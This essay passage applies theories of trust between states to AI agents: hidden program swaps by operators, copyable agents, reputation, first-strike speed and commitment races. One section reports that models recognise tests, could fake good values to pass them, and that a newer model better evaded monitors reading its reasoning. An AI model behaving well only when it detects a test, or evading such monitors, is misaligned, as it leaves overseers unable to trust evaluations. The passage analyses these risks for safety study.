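A readable program is useful evidence only if it is the one that will act. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that a company may say it is running one agent while it runs another. Suppose an inspection identifies a program's motives perfectly, but half of greedy operators can show the inspector a peaceful program and run a different one. An observer who initially thinks an operator is equally likely to be peaceful or greedy, and then sees a peaceful program, should be only two-thirds confident that the operator is peaceful. This just meets the earlier trust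 threshold, and only if nothing else can go wrong. Cryptographic proofs of which program produced a given output could help, but Hammond and colleagues list them among the technologies that still need development.

The operator can also retrain the agent or give it new instructions between one message and the next. An honest agent with a greedy operator is like an ambassador who sincerely promises peace on behalf of a greedy government. The other side therefore also needs to know the operator's motives, which it can't learn by reading the agent's code.

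An operator could lock the agent so that nobody could alter it for a time. Hammond and colleagues describe the danger of irrevocable commitments, citing the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. A locked promise not to attack is much safer than a locked threat, but others may learn to exploit an agent that cannot respond to them.

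### When good behaviour is a response to a test

Outsiders cannot easily read a network's motives, so they judge it largely by its behaviour, often in tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when someone was testing it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this awareness in 41 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), a technical report on the next version, described more signs of it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

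A security seeker could recognise a test as easily as a greedy agent could, so these findings do not show that the models are greedy. But they make good behaviour less informative. Suppose a security seeker always passes a test, while a greedy agent always passes if it recognises the test and passes 20 per cent of the time if it does not.

| How often a greedy agent recognises the test | Trust after a pass, starting from 50% |
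|---|---|
| Never | 83% |
| 41% of the time | 65% |
| Always | 50% |

If an agent's chance of recognising each test were independent of the others, running more tests would solve the problem. A greedy agent with a 41 per cent chance of recognising each test would pass ten in a row less than once in 500 attempts. But an agent that recognises one test from a particular detail will probably recognise others that share it. An agent that always recognised the tests would pass all ten, and its results would give an observer no reason to trust it.

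*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model only pretending to have good values could still pass many of OpenAI's published tests. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI partly concedes the general point, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

DiGiovanni and Clifton had to solve a small version of the same problem. A program that knew it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and then defect in the real game, so they hide from each program how many layers of simulation surround it. Doing the same for a language model would require tests that it cannot tell from real work. The GPT-6.2 results suggest that such tests are getting harder to make as models improve.

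### What can a copyable agent give up?

An agent that publicly deletes itself gives up nothing if its operator has kept a backup. Hammond and colleagues expect software agents to receive little trust by default, partly because operators can create and destroy them easily.

An operator can still give up things that are hard to copy, such as money, computing power or access to other people's systems. As with the island state's landing ships, these should be more useful for attack than for defence. A good reputation is also hard to copy, and Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can build one. An honest agent would lose nothing by putting its reputation at stake, provided that cheats could not take a new name.

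Copying makes reputation less effective, however. In the first payoff table, a greedy actor gains 1 by exploiting a partner instead of cooperating. If its reputation were worth 50, it would not risk that reputation to exploit a single partner. But an operator with 1,000 copies sharing the same reputation could exploit 1,000 partners at once, gaining 1,000 and losing 50. A separate deposit of more than 1 for each deal would prevent this, but somebody would have to hold the deposits and decide when to keep them. Agents under such an authority would no longer be in anarchy.

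Copying can also help an honest agent. Hammond and colleagues point out that others could run the agent's code on many inputs before dealing with it. States cannot test each other this way, because their leaders cannot be copied. A copy of the agent would have to include its current instructions, and the tests would be useful only if the copy could not tell them from real dealings.

### Does speed reward the first to attack?

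On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues say that automated trading contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. They argue that competition pushes people to use agents that act much faster than their human overseers, who have little time to step in when something goes wrong.

Striking first gives an agent an advantage when the attack can disable the victim before it responds, for example by taking over its accounts. Speed alone does not create this advantage if both agents are equally fast, because the victim can respond as quickly as the attacker struck. Even a disabled agent can return and punish its attacker if it has a safe backup, which Fearon's gunslingers could not do.

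In the earlier example, a first-strike advantage raised the trust threshold to 80 per cent. A backup that raised the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 1.5 would lower the threshold to 50 per cent. Secure backups could therefore offset a considerable first-strike advantage, but only for losses that a backup can restore. Restoring an agent from a backup does not recover secrets stolen from it or repair a power station it was protecting.

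Agents can also build trust faster than governments can. Two governments might need years for a series of small reciprocal steps, but two agents could exchange a thousand small favours in a minute. As in Kydd's two-round game, though, the favours must not be too small, because an agent waiting for one large prize would still return a thousand favours worth almost nothing.

Speed may be more dangerous when agents have something to divide. Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. Suppose two agents each commit irrevocably to demanding 60 per cent of a resource and fighting if refused. They will fight even if each can read the other's code perfectly, because by then neither can back down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that most work on program games studies the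 equilibria rather than what happens when players fail to settle on the same one. Two security seekers who already agree on what belongs to whom would have much less reason to enter such a race.

### Which agents fit which account?

Kydd's account fits AI agents better than states when each agent can check which program the other is running and the operators cannot secretly change it. The agents must also be able to survive a betrayal and to test each other in ways a greedy agent cannot recognise. If they can also reveal private information conditionally, they can avoid much of the danger Montgomery described. Where short programs can make the important decisions, agents might cooperate without learning each other's motives, which goes further than Kydd claimed.

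The critics' account fits better when rival companies or governments keep their models secret and can alter them at will, especially if one fast attack could do permanent damage. An agent may then have less reason to trust its neighbour than a state would. A government usually needs months of visible preparation to turn a peaceful army into an aggressive one, while an operator could make its agents aggressive with a few lines of new instructions. This gives agents a good reason to guard themselves but, as with states, a reason to attack only if guarding is unlikely to work.

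Most of today's agents are closer to the critics' conditions. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that mutual transparency between agents had not yet found practical applications. The most likely exceptions are agents on a single company's platform, where the owner controls the machines and can confirm what they are running. But the owner can also punish an agent that cheats, so the agents that could most easily prove their motives often have the least need to. Rival governments' agents would need the proof much more, but they would have to produce it without an owner both sides trusted.
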